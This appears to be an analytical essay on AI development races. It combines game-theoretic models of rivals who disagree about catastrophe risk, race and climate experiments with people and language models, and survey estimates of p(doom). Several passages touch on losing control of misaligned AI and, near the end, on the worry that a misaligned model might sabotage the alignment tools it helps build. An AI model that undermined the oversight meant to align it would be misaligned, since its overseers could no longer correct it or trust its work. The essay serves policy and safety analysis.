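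Abraham and colleagues keep h constant, but note that it might rise as knowledge accumulates. If racing added one percentage point of risk and interim returns were equal, a trigger that treated h as fixed would stop working once h passed about one third. A pact would then be weakest when AGI was near. If both countries foresaw this, the pact might fail sooner, because the threat of a future race deters little when both already expect one.

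They also stress that countries can punish cheating only if they can detect it. Repeated play doesn't help in every model, either. Root extends his one-shot game between the United States and China with "wonder weapons" made possible by AGI, repeated play, and the option of a preemptive strike, and each addition intensifies competition. Cooperation becomes possible only when he includes accumulating existential and systemic risks from misuse, misalignment or the spread of the technology. He is considering cooperation on nonproliferation, which is narrower than a joint slowdown.

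### Trust in the rival, and agreement about the danger

*Racing to Ruin* assumes that stopping is permanent and ends the danger, and that the two firms may doubt each other. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes past a certain level of capability, because the first to stop there knows that the other will see it and have no reason to continue. If the firms learn of a stop too slowly, racing forever is also an equilibrium. In one of the paper's examples, this happens when the average delay is more than 15 units of time.

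Fudenberg and Koh then allow for the possibility that a rival is irrational and will never stop. In the same example with an average delay of 2, the outcome depends on how likely each firm thinks it is that the other is rational:

- Below about 9%, both firms race until disaster in every equilibrium.
- Between 9% and 17%, they may stop together immediately or race forever.
- Above 17%, rational firms usually stop. At 50%, the chance that two rational firms race forever is at most about 4%.

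These firms need so little trust because a safe stop is worth more than eight times as much to them as an endless race. More generally, Fudenberg and Koh find that faster news can make cooperation harder. When each firm thinks there is about an 8% chance that its rival is rational, the two can stop together if the average delay is 3. If the delay falls to 1, each prefers to keep going until it has confirmed that the other has stopped, so neither stops. Cooperation becomes possible again only when the delay drops below about 0.6, because a firm that stops first can then expect a rational rival to follow almost immediately.

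In all these models, the firms or countries know how dangerous the race is and agree about it. Fudenberg and Koh's firms know the hazard at every level of capability, and in the pacing model they also know where the safety threshold is and how fast it is moving. Abraham and colleagues also have their two countries see the danger alike, but they say that different perceptions would change the payoffs and perhaps the choices. At an effective hazard of 0.9, two firms can pace because each puts the hazard at 0.9 and knows that the other does too. A rational rival that put it at 0.4 would keep racing, and another firm might not be able to tell it from the irrational rival that never stops.

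## Do people and AI models slow down in race experiments when risk rises?

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms know the hazard and choose the response with the highest payoff. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han used an online experiment to test how people respond. They recruited 471 people between June 2024 and July 2025, and 340 finished. Raising the stated risk made little difference to how often participants chose speed over safety.

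### A race for £2

Each participant played a company racing against one other participant's company. In every round, both chose at the same time between safe development, which took them one step forward, and unsafe development, which took them 1.5 steps. They also earned points:

| | Rival safe | Rival unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe** | 1 | 0.6 |
| **Unsafe** | 2.4 | 2 |

Each round on its own was a deadlock. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. The player with more steps at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

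After the last round, the winner, or either player in a tie, could suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in the race. A loser faced no such risk. The chance of a setback was a maximum risk, p, multiplied by the share of rounds in which that player had been unsafe. If p was 60%, a winner who had been unsafe in half the rounds faced a 30% chance of a setback.

Two players who are always safe can expect 59 points each, from half the prize plus one point for each of nine rounds. Two who are always unsafe can expect 68(1 − p) points each. These are equal when p is about 13%. Above that, both players would do better if both were always safe, so the race as a whole becomes a social dilemma even though each round is still a deadlock.

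A player who is always unsafe against an always-safe rival can expect 121.6(1 − p), and the rival gets 5.4. If players had to choose one policy for the whole race, their game would depend on p as follows:

| Maximum risk (p) | T | R | P | S | Game | Unsafe choices in the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 109.4 | 59 | 61.2 | 5.4 | Deadlock | 64% |
| 30% | 85.1 | 59 | 47.6 | 5.4 | Prisoner's dilemma | Not tested |
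| 60% | 48.6 | 59 | 27.2 | 5.4 | Assurance game | 56% |
| 90% | 12.2 | 59 | 6.8 | 5.4 | Assurance game | 56% |

Under the assurance game's confidence formula, a player would need to be about 68% sure that its rival will play safe when p is 60%, but only about 3% sure when p is 90%. Domingos and Han preregistered a prediction that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%, but they found no difference.

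They added the 10% condition after seeing those results. People chose the unsafe option about eight percentage points more often under that condition, but this difference is uncertain. It is statistically significant in a simple comparison of participants, but not in regressions that adjust for nationality and other characteristics and account for how two people in the same race influence each other.

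Participants may have considered the risk even though their response was flat, because they could mix safe and unsafe rounds. Suppose p is 90% and the rival is unsafe in five rounds out of nine. A player who is unsafe in six rounds wins the race but has a 60% chance of a setback, for an expected 46 points. A player who is always safe loses the race and gets 7 points. Someone who expected an average rival therefore had good reason to be unsafe more than half the time, even at the highest risk.

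### Following the rival

The rival's previous choice predicted people's choices better than the level of risk did. The odds that a participant would choose the unsafe option were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had chosen it in the previous round. Participants' general willingness to take risks, measured by a gambling task before the race, did not predict their choices.

The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players had been safe, each step of a player's lead lowered the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter. This estimate is barely statistically significant, and only in the regression that includes the player's first move. After a round in which only the player had been unsafe, the estimate is slightly in the opposite direction. Players can fall behind only if their rival has been unsafe more often, so it is hard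 to tell whether they are reacting to being behind or to the rival's behavior.

Domingos and Han looked for these patterns after their registered predictions failed, and they warn against reading them as cause and effect. If the response to rivals is real, it gives some support to models in which a developer's restraint depends on what its rivals do, and one careless developer could make others careless without changing anyone's estimate of the danger.

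### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the same game, each racing against a copy of itself. Over the first five rounds, GPT-5-nano chose the unsafe option 17% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22%, Claude Opus 5 33% and GPT-5.4-nano 54%. People chose it 56% of the time, and the three Gemini models between 73% and 83%.

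The models also differed in how they responded to risk. These are the rates of unsafe choices for the five models with published figures at each level, next to those for people:

| | p = 10% | p = 60% | p = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
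| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

The Gemini models slowed down much more than people did as the risk rose, although they were more reckless to begin with. Claude Opus 5 responded even more sharply. It was unsafe in nearly every decision at the lowest risk and in almost none at the highest, so its average of 33% doesn't describe its behavior at either extreme. GPT-5-nano was cautious at every level, so its low average is weak evidence that danger deters it. With only ten races for each model at each level of risk, small differences in the table may be due to chance.

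People's play varied far more than any one model's. Pham and colleagues sorted the first five rounds of play into eleven common patterns. The human participants showed all eleven, while Claude Opus 5 showed only two. A simulated race between copies of one model would therefore leave out much of the variety a real rival might show.

The instructions given to a model could affect its choices more than the level of risk did. In some races, the prompt described the company's executive as anywhere from cautious to bold about taking risks. Going from the most cautious description to the boldest raised the rate of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. If a company let one of these models decide how fast to go, the model's choices would largely reflect the attitude the company had written into the prompt.

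It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested comprehension in detail on a different, smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but worked out the current state of the race only 37% of the time and an expected payoff only 17% of the time. They also ran races with three to five players using the two GPT models in the table, and neither became steadily less safe as the number of players grew. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, by contrast, extra rivals make every team more reckless.

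### When everyone shares the loss

In these races, a setback hurts only the player who suffers it. Experiments on climate change have studied a loss that falls on everyone. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* describes the original version, in which six people received €40 each and had ten rounds to put €120 into a common fund. Each player could pay in €0, €2 or €4 per round. If the group missed the target, there was a 10%, 50% or 90% chance that its members would lose whatever they had kept.

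An equal share of the target costs each player €20 and leaves €20. If nobody pays, each player keeps €40(1 − p) on average, where p is the risk, so the target is worth reaching only if the risk is above 50%. Half of the groups reached it when the risk was 90%, and none did when it was 10%. People responded to the shared danger in the direction the theory predicts, but at 90% risk half of the groups still failed, even though success would have left everyone much better off. As in an assurance game, paying nothing is also an equilibrium, because one player's money is wasted if the others don't pay.

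*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tested five language models in this game, with the risk varied from zero to 100%. Four of the models paid about an equal share at every level of risk above zero. At 10%, that left each player with 20 units instead of the 36 it could have expected by paying nothing. Four of the five also paid when the risk was zero, which even a strong fear of loss would not explain.

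Three of the models usually answered correctly when asked separately whether paying or keeping the money had the higher expected value. Their answers changed with the risk, but their payments hardly did. When the prompt said that only the player's own final payoff mattered, most of them paid much less at zero risk, but only GPT-5.6 Luna clearly distinguished between low and high risk, paying about 8 units at 10% risk and 20 at 90%.

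Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite took part in both studies. It acted unsafely most of the time in the race but almost always paid exactly its share into the shared fund. Neither result is a good measure of how cooperative the model is in general. A developer that saw only the shared-fund result might conclude that the model cooperated because of the danger, when it would have paid the same without any.

Such cooperation can also be fragile. Groups made up entirely of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite always reached the target. When Huynh and colleagues replaced one of the six players with Qwen3-235B, which usually stopped contributing in the last round, only 11 of 30 groups reached it. The other five players had contributed exactly enough to succeed if everyone did the same, so the group fell short if one player gave less.

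### Known and unknown thresholds

Players of the shared-fund game know exactly how much they must pay to be safe. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) examined what happens when players don't know this amount. The researchers divided 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany into groups of ten. Each student could contribute up to ten cheap chips, at €0.10 each, and ten expensive ones, at €1 each. Each contributed chip paid every member of the group €0.05. If the group contributed too few chips, each member lost about €15. Before contributing, the students proposed a group target and pledged individual contributions, but neither was binding.

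In half of the groups, students knew that they needed 150 chips to avoid the catastrophe. Eighteen of these 20 groups avoided it, including all ten in which the loss could be anything from €10 to €20. In the other 20 groups, the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips. Sixteen of them contributed too little to have any chance of avoiding the catastrophe. The other four had at most a 20% chance, and none of them avoided it.

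Uncertainty about the threshold turns an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma because it reduces what a student gains by buying one more chip. If a group is one chip short of a known threshold, a student who pays €1 for that chip avoids a loss of €15. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 100 to 200, one more chip within that range lowers the chance of catastrophe by only one percentage point. That is worth €0.15 to the student who buys it, or €0.20 with the chip's ordinary return, which is less than the €1 it costs. The chip is worth €2 to the group as a whole, so each student wants the others to buy more.

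This reasoning also predicts how much uncertainty a group can tolerate. An expensive chip is worth buying only if the range of possible thresholds is no wider than 15/(1 − 0.05), or about 15.8 chips. In a follow-up, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested three more ranges with 300 more students and compared them with two conditions from the first study:

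| Threshold | Value of one more chip to its buyer | Average group contribution | Students who kept their pledge | Results for ten groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15.05 if it is the last one needed | 151 | 98% | Eight avoided catastrophe |
| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | 154 | 80% | Four were certain to avoid it; six had a 30% to 80% chance |
| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | 117 | 55% | None avoided it |
| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | 113 | 46% | None avoided it |
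| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | 77 | 18% | One had a 7% chance; the rest had none |

Cooperation collapsed between the second and third rows, as the theory predicted, although the range grew by only ten chips. The students still said they wanted to cooperate. With a range of 140 to 160, they proposed an average target of 161 but then contributed 117. Even the group that contributed the most had no chance of succeeding, because its 139 chips were one below the bottom of the range.

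Even with the widest range of possible thresholds, students still gave far more than the zero predicted for purely selfish players. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, which reviews later experiments, reports that people cooperate more with an uncertain threshold than with none.

AI developers are closer to the bottom of the table than to the top. Unlike Fudenberg and Koh's firms, they can't know how capable a system can become before control is likely to fail, or how much testing it needs. If the limit could be almost anywhere, one more month of testing lowers the risk only slightly, while the developer that does the testing bears the whole cost. But two rivals would have less reason to free-ride than ten students, because each would receive half the shared benefit of its own caution instead of a tenth.

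### From small stakes to states and companies

The race experiment offered its winners about £2. People may take risks with £2 that they wouldn't take with a company or a country, so real decision-makers could respond more to risk. But the prize in a real race is also far larger, and the experiment can't show whether the larger prize or the larger potential loss matters more.

A more specific problem is that losing the race was almost as bad as suffering a setback. A player who suffered a setback got nothing, and an always-safe player who lost to an always-unsafe rival got 5.4 points, compared with 121.6 for a winner who avoided a setback. These payoffs give about 0.96 on the enmity scale of Armstrong and colleagues, compared with 0.14 for those in the worked example. People who accept a 60% risk of a setback to avoid losing this game might behave quite differently if a setback were many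 times worse than losing.

The setback also could affect only a winner who had been unsafe, whereas a state that loses an AI race would still suffer if the winner lost control. Whether this makes the experiment too pessimistic or too optimistic depends on whether the rival might stop, as with the shared catastrophe in Tan's model. The climate games include a shared loss, but they have no race, and a player who contributes less saves a few euros without gaining power over the others. Rival states may therefore be unable to match the players' success when the threshold was known.

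*Immediate action is the best strategy when facing uncertain climate change* questions another feature of the shared-fund game, which is that any loss comes once, at the end, and takes everything. Climate damage can come in many stages, so the game describes it poorly, but a single total loss is fairly close to what people fear from a misaligned superintelligence.

All of these experiments gave players a probability, or a range in which every value was equally likely. Domingos and Han displayed each participant's current risk on the screen. A laboratory deciding whether to train a larger model has no such number. According to *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns*, some studies found that groups do worse when they don't know how likely each possible threshold is, while others found no significant difference.

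Stating a probability also keeps participants from disagreeing about the danger. Each player in the race knew that the other had received the same instructions, and every student in Magdeburg saw the same range. Participants could doubt whether a partner would cooperate, but they had no reason to think the partner put the risk at 5% if they themselves put it at 50%. None of these experiments gave rivals different estimates of the same danger.

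## What happens when rivals disagree about the risk?

Suppose that A puts the probability of catastrophe at 30% and B puts it at 2%. They agree about the value of every outcome, and each knows what the other believes. Against a rival who shared its estimate, A would be in an assurance game and B in a deadlock. In the table, A's payoff comes first and uses A's estimate, and B's payoff uses B's estimate:

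| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 0, 0 | −29.8, 8 |
| **A races** | −20, −5.72 | −24.9, 1.14 |

B does better by racing whatever A does. A knows this and races too, because it would get −24.9 by racing and −29.8 by holding back. Mutual racing is the only equilibrium, although A would much rather that nobody built.

If B's estimate is 5%, the outcome is the same, because B is then in a prisoner's dilemma and still races whatever A does. But B would accept an enforceable halt, which it would refuse at 2%.

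### Both estimates must be above the threshold

One actor with a risk estimate below the 10% threshold is enough to start a race, and making the other actor more worried doesn't stop it. Even at an estimate of 90%, A gains 0.7 by racing against a rival that is sure to race, so raising A's estimate from 30% to 90% would not change its choice. Raising B's estimate from 5% to 11%, however, would make restraint possible.

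The distance between the two estimates doesn't determine the game:

| A's estimate | B's estimate | Gap | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11% | 9% | 2 points | Both race |
| 30% | 2% | 28 points | Both race |
| 90% | 5% | 85 points | Both race |
| 60% | 15% | 45 points | Assurance game for both |

In the last row, A needs to be only about 5% sure that B will hold back, while B needs to be about 54% sure that A will, so reassurance matters most for the less worried side.

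If A doesn't know what B believes, it may hold back by mistake. If A puts the risk at 30%, it needs to be only about 20% confident that B will hold back, so a one-in-four chance that B is equally worried and will do so is enough. But if B actually puts the risk at 2%, B will race, and A will get −29.8 by holding back instead of the −24.9 it would get by racing. Two worried rivals can also race by mistake if each is nearly sure that the other is unworried.

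Rivals who agree about the probability can still disagree about the stakes, which changes their thresholds. Suppose both put q at 15%, but B values victory at 20 instead of 10. B's threshold is then 18%, so it races and A follows. Differences in values can also offset differences in belief. If A put q at 30% and B put it at only 6%, both could still hold back if B valued catastrophe at −190, because B's threshold would then be 5%.

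All of this assumes that A's caution can't make B's race safer. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a state that pauses may still win, and one state may pause while the other races, a result they call "Subversion". They leave differing beliefs to future work, but their formulas allow each state its own view of how bad a catastrophe would be. Suppose two evenly matched states are in a fairly predictable, winner-takes-all race. A thinks a catastrophe would be ten times as bad as a safe win is good, while B thinks it would be only as bad as a safe win is good. A then pauses whatever B does, and B races whatever A does. Because B keeps racing, A's pause lowers the risk of catastrophe only from 15% to about 12%, while A's chance of winning falls from 50% to 18%.

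### Why honest actors may keep disagreeing

A and B know each other's estimates but don't move closer together, which may seem odd. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) discusses a theorem by Robert Aumann that rules out such disagreement between ideal reasoners. If two rational people start from the same prior (the probability they assign before seeing any evidence), and their current estimates and their rationality are common knowledge, those estimates must be equal. B would infer from A's 30% that A had seen something alarming, A would infer from B's 2% that B had seen something reassuring, and they would keep adjusting until they agreed.

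Real rivals may start with different estimates of the risk. Suppose a safety test gives a result that is three times as likely if the race would end in catastrophe as if it wouldn't. An actor that started at 30% should move to 56%, and one that started at 2% should move to about 6%. Both have reasoned correctly from the same evidence, yet the second actor is still below the threshold, and the gap between them has grown from 28 percentage points to 50.

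Some of the difference in priors may come from temperament. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), people who expect more danger from biology also tend to expect more from AI and nuclear weapons, even when the risks seem unconnected. Its author suspects that pessimists are more likely to become experts on catastrophe, and that their work doesn't necessarily correct their pessimism. But *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that the AI experts who know least about AI safety are also the least concerned, which may be because studying the danger makes people worried or because worried people choose to study it. As long as both explanations are plausible, B can discount the warnings of A's experts, and A can dismiss B's experts as uninformed.

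Two governments can exchange test results more easily than they can agree on what a future system would do, so more data may not settle their disagreement. *Why They Disagree* (2025) sorts the premises in arguments about AI risk by type. Factual claims make up 39% of the premises about existential risk but only 19% of the root disagreements. About 40% of the root disagreements concern causal models, or how one thing would lead to another, and 26% concern forecasts.

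Rivals may also have private information, which Abraham and colleagues leave out of their model. Sharing it could narrow a disagreement, but rivals have reasons not to. For example, a test that shows why an AI model is dangerous may also reveal what the AI can do.

Warnings are also hard to believe in a race, because A is better off if B holds back, whatever A thinks of the danger. If A puts the risk at 30%, B's restraint raises A's payoff from −24.9 to 0, provided A holds back as well. If A puts it at 2%, B's restraint raises A's payoff from 1.14 to 8, because A can race alone. A would therefore give the same warning whether or not A believed it, so B learns little from hearing it.

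Self-interest can distort beliefs without anyone lying. Believing that the danger is low, or that their company is more careful than its rivals, lets staff keep their jobs and the company keep its investors. The race also weakens the usual incentive to correct such errors, because an actor that is sure its rival will race has little reason to fund research on q when almost no result would change its choice.

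### The unilateralist's curse

Even if nobody is biased or selfish, disagreement makes dangerous projects more likely to go ahead. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse. It arises when several people can each take an action that affects everyone, and each decides independently whether it would do good. Their estimates will differ, so a harmful action will go ahead if even one person, usually the one who most underestimates the harm, is optimistic enough to take it.

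The winner's curse in auctions works the same way. When bidders independently estimate the value of an oil field, the highest bid tends to come from whoever overestimated it the most, so the winner pays too much even if the average estimate is accurate.

In the model by Bostrom and colleagues, the true value of a project is V, and each of N people sees V plus a random error. Each acts if their estimate is positive. Let F(x) be the probability that an error is less than x. The probability that at least one person acts is

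1 − F(−V)^N

To apply this to the worked example, suppose that the true chance of catastrophe is 20%, twice the threshold. Developers' estimates are right on average but have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. A developer is willing to build alone if its estimate is below 10%, which requires an error of at least one standard deviation. The chance that somebody is willing to build then depends on how many developers there are:

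| Number of developers | Chance that at least one would build |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16% |
| 2 | 29% |
| 4 | 50% |
| 10 | 82% |

A race makes the curse worse. In the original model, the cautious people only suffer the effects of what the optimist does, but in the worked example they also start building, because they would rather race than let the optimist win. One developer's mistaken estimate can therefore lead all four to race, even though the other three correctly judged that nobody should build.

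A mistaken belief about a rival can have a similar effect, as it did with the physicist Joseph Rotblat. In 1939 he realized that uranium might sustain an explosive chain reaction and decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, he judged that Germany was probably working on a bomb and confided in colleagues. Bostrom and colleagues write that this set off Britain's atomic bomb project. Rotblat later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat.

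The curse can also prevent useful action. If every member of a group must agree to a project, the most pessimistic member can block it even when it would do good. A rule that gave every state a veto over advanced AI would prevent reckless development, but it might also prevent development that was safe enough. A pause that needs every state's consent has the opposite weakness, because the state least in favor of the pause can block it.

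One remedy is for each developer to ask what it would believe if it learned that its estimate of the danger was the lowest. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how much caution this requires when projects are as likely to be good as bad and errors in estimating their value are as large as the typical differences between projects. A person acting alone should go ahead if the estimated value is above zero. With two people, each should require an estimate of at least 0.54 standard deviations, and with four people, at least 1. But the correction works only if everyone makes it, because a developer that ignores it will be the one that builds, however cautious its rivals are.

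If five developers with the errors described above held a majority vote and obeyed it, they would wrongly decide to build about 3% of the time, compared with 58% if any one of them could start building alone. This improvement depends on their errors being independent, and developers who hire from the same universities and read the same papers may make the same errors. A vote also can't settle a disagreement between two states, because neither has a majority.

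Bostrom and colleagues concede that history doesn't clearly support a rule against acting alone, since much progress came from mavericks whom most of their contemporaries would have stopped. But they suggest that successes may be easier to remember than failures, and that people in the past may have been too deferential for other reasons. The essay *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* makes the progress that came from mavericks its main objection to such a rule. The historical record is also a weaker guide to an AI race because it contains only mistakes that humanity survived. The case for tolerating mavericks is strongest where others can undo what they did.

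### What could bring the confident actor to stop?

Disagreement can make a bargain easier. If A puts q at 30% and B puts it at 2%, A would give up as much as 24.9 to have both sides halt instead of race. B would need a little more than 8 to agree, because it expects 8 from racing while A holds back. If A could restart fast enough to deny B any advantage, B would need only a little more than 1.14. Two rivals who both put q at 2% could not make such a deal, because both would expect to gain from the race.

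The payment might be money, access to technology or a concession on an unrelated dispute. A would have to spread it over time and check that B was complying, because B could take a single payment in advance and build anyway. Payments also give B a reason to understate its concern. If B privately put q at 30% and trusted A, it might halt without payment, but it could gain more by claiming to put q at 2%.

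Shrinking the prize has a more limited effect. Suppose the winner must share its gains until winning and losing are each worth 3, the average of 10 and −4. B's threshold falls from 10% to 3.2%. B would now prefer that nobody build AI if it estimated the risk at 5%, but at 2% it would still want AI built, no matter who built it. Sharing would remove A's reason to race against B, but B could still build AI alone, and A would still expect a 30% chance of catastrophe if it did.

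Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, finds a similar pattern in a simulation of three competing laboratories. A common limit on the share of computing power spent on capability research would make the race much safer. Removing the contest for the prize achieves more than 90% of that reduction in risk if development at full speed carries a 75% risk of catastrophe, and 69% if it carries a 25% risk. These figures fall to 65% and 44% under a method that attributes more of the reduction to making each laboratory account for the danger it creates for the others. Under both methods, removing the contest achieves a smaller share of the reduction when the danger is smaller, as a confident actor believes it is.

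A joint pause is easier to reach in the model by Roussel and colleagues. In the example where A pauses and B races, suppose that a safe loss is worth 30% as much as a safe win. B will then join a pause if it thinks a catastrophe would be at least 0.8 times as bad as a win is good, compared with 1.6 times when a safe loss is worth nothing. B puts the ratio at 1, so it pauses too, even though its beliefs haven't changed. Reducing the advantage of winning leads B to pause here because pausing doesn't mean giving up the technology.

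A third approach is to agree in advance about what evidence would justify stopping. Suppose A and B agree to race unless a joint test finds that the leading system is misaligned, in which case both stop. The test catches half of all misaligned systems and raises a false alarm for 5% of aligned ones. If both sides keep the agreement, B's expected payoff rises from 1.14 to about 1.9, and A's rises from −24.9 to −11.5. B can accept these terms because it expects an alarm only about 6% of the time.

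B must also be willing to stop when the alarm sounds. If the test gave false alarms for 5% of aligned systems, an alarm would raise B's estimate of the risk from 2% to about 17%. That is above its threshold, so B would stop if it trusted A to do the same. With a 20% false alarm rate, B would still gain by signing, but an alarm would raise its estimate only to about 5%. B would then have an incentive to break its promise, so the agreement would need penalties. Without penalties, the test must be accurate enough for an alarm to persuade the more confident side to stop.

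Many proposals would stop development first and look for evidence of safety afterward. In mid-1974, for example, American microbiologists suspended research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until scientists agreed on safety guidelines at a conference at Asilomar in February 1975. The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, similarly calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it would be safe and controllable. An actor who puts the risk at 30% would welcome that order, but one who puts it at 2% would expect to lose by waiting, and would want to know beforehand what evidence would end the ban and how long it would take to gather.

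## How far apart are the rivals' beliefs today?

Real rivals seldom state their beliefs as precisely as A and B do in the worked example. Some heads of AI laboratories have given a probability of catastrophe and others refuse to, while American and Chinese leaders discuss control of AI without giving odds. Many of the published figures are close to the example's 10% threshold, so small differences in what people mean by their figures can change which game the rivals are playing.

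### What the heads of laboratories say

People in the field call a personal estimate of this kind "p(doom)". *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview* (Shontell, 2026) puts Dario Amodei's at 10% to 25% and Elon Musk's at 10% to 20%. Amodei, who heads Anthropic, gave his range in a 2023 interview as the combined risk from faulty models, misuse and conflict over AI. Musk warned of a 20% chance of human extinction on Joe Rogan's podcast in 2025, according to The Journal.

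Sam Altman of OpenAI won't put a number on the chance that AI kills everyone. In July 2026 he thought it probably wouldn't, as TMZ's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Won't Put a Number on A.I. Wiping Out Humanity* (2026) reported. In September he said he didn't know how anyone could estimate whether the chance was 10%. Yet he called even a 10% risk of extinction by the end of the decade unacceptable, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI's Altman Won't Do IPO This Year, Calls AI Extinction Risk 'Unacceptable'* (2026). Baig (2026), in *OpenAI's Sam Altman rules out IPO this year*, quotes him as saying that everyone involved has a tremendous responsibility "whether it's 10 or eight or six".

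Taken literally, these remarks are evidence of how much risk Altman would accept, but not of how much risk he thinks there is. An actor who would refuse to build at a 6% risk must think catastrophe at least 16 times as bad as victory is good. Altman may have meant only that companies should work hard to reduce such a risk. But he also told Shontell that he would stand up to his investors if he needed to pause or stop development.

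Shontell (2026) argues in *Can superintelligence ever be controlled?* that people can stay in control of AI if the industry puts safety ahead of speed and competition. This implies a higher q for a race than for careful development, but he doesn't give a value for either.

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also declines to give a figure. In a July 2025 interview with Lex Fridman, he called the risk "definitely non-zero" and probably not negligible. He, Altman and Amodei all signed a one-sentence statement in 2023 that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Musk and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta did not sign it. Musk's estimate of the risk is fairly high, so the fact that Zuckerberg didn't sign is poor evidence that he thinks the risk is low.

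Yann LeCun, who founded AMI Labs, is much less worried. In *Here's how AI could kill us all*, Scribner (2026) reports LeCun's view that any such estimate is a wild guess and that doom is far less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Scribner lists no estimate from the head of a Chinese laboratory. Alibaba has a plan for superintelligence, but an executive could share that ambition whether they put q at 1% or 20%.

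### From p(doom) to q

None of these numbers exactly matches q in the worked example, which covers only misaligned AI built in a race. As Scribner notes, some people use "doom" to mean human extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or a loss of human control over society. Some also count deliberate misuse. If a third of the danger in Amodei's range came from misuse and conflict, his figure for misalignment would be about 7% to 17%, which includes the 10% threshold.

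Time limits have the opposite effect. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10%. A forecast with a deadline depends partly on whether anyone builds a sufficiently powerful system in time. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance of that would have to put the risk from building one above 20% to reach the same total.

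An estimate also depends on how the forecaster expects developers to behave. A person who expects governments to step in before the most dangerous stage could report a p(doom) of 5% and still think an unrestrained race would carry a 30% risk. The payoff table should use the 30% figure.

### What surveys of researchers find

In late 2023, AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. Its report, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), gives a median estimate of 5% for the chance that future AI causes human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power. The mean was about 16%, because a minority gave very high figures.

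Another group of respondents estimated the chance that human inability to control AI would cause the same result. Their median was 10% and their mean about 19%. Losing control is only one way for AI to cause extinction, so it can't be more likely than all the ways combined. Different people answered the two questions, so nobody contradicted themselves, but the median for the narrower question was twice that for the broader one. In the worked example, that difference would move the typical researcher from a prisoner's dilemma to the edge of an assurance game.

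Depending on the wording, 38% to 51% of respondents put the risk at 10% or more. Restraint without penalties requires both rivals to be above the threshold. Two respondents picked at random would both put the risk at 10% or more only about 14% to 26% of the time. This measures how divided the profession was and is not a forecast, because laboratory heads are not a random sample and AI has advanced a great deal since 2023.

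A newer survey of 272 experts, by MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland, covers 2025 to 2030. Scribner reproduces some of its estimates of the chance of catastrophic harm if development continues on its current path: 21.5% for dangerous AI capabilities, 21% for cyberattacks and weapons, and 12.8% for false information. Few people would expect false information to wipe out humanity, so "catastrophic" here probably covers much smaller disasters than the one valued at −90 in the worked example. Reading the 21.5% as an estimate of q would therefore be a mistake.

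Individual experts disagree even more than the averages suggest. The AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy has put p(doom) at 99.99%. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, told CNN in August 2026 that it was between 10% and 20%, but added that anybody who gives such a number is just reporting a gut feeling. This imprecision matters a lot near the threshold, because an actor who says 12% but would be equally comfortable saying 8% doesn't know which game it is in.

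### Will today's methods carry over?

Much of the disagreement among alignment specialists concerns systems that don't exist yet. Hubinger, who wrote *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, accepts that most current models are fairly well aligned, but doubts that oversight will keep working once models surpass their overseers. According to VandeHei and Allen, he said in September 2026 that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one.

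Those on the other side mainly hope that AI will help developers make the jump. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe an OpenAI plan, which the company may since have dropped, to build an AI researcher of roughly human ability and use it to align stronger systems. Google DeepMind has also published an approach in which future AI would improve human oversight, or even make it unnecessary. In the most hopeful version, each generation helps align a successor only slightly more capable than itself, so nobody has to supervise a vastly smarter system with methods designed for today's chatbots.

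How reassuring this is depends on how reliable each step is. Suppose it takes ten generations to reach superintelligence, and nobody can detect or correct a failure later. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, the total risk is 9.6%, just below the 10% threshold. If each succeeds 98% of the time, the total risk is 18%. Two specialists could therefore watch the same handover from one model to the next, both judge it very likely to have worked, and still put the total risk on opposite sides of the threshold. An optimist would reply that better tools may later catch errors that earlier ones missed, while a pessimist would worry that a misaligned model might be building those tools.

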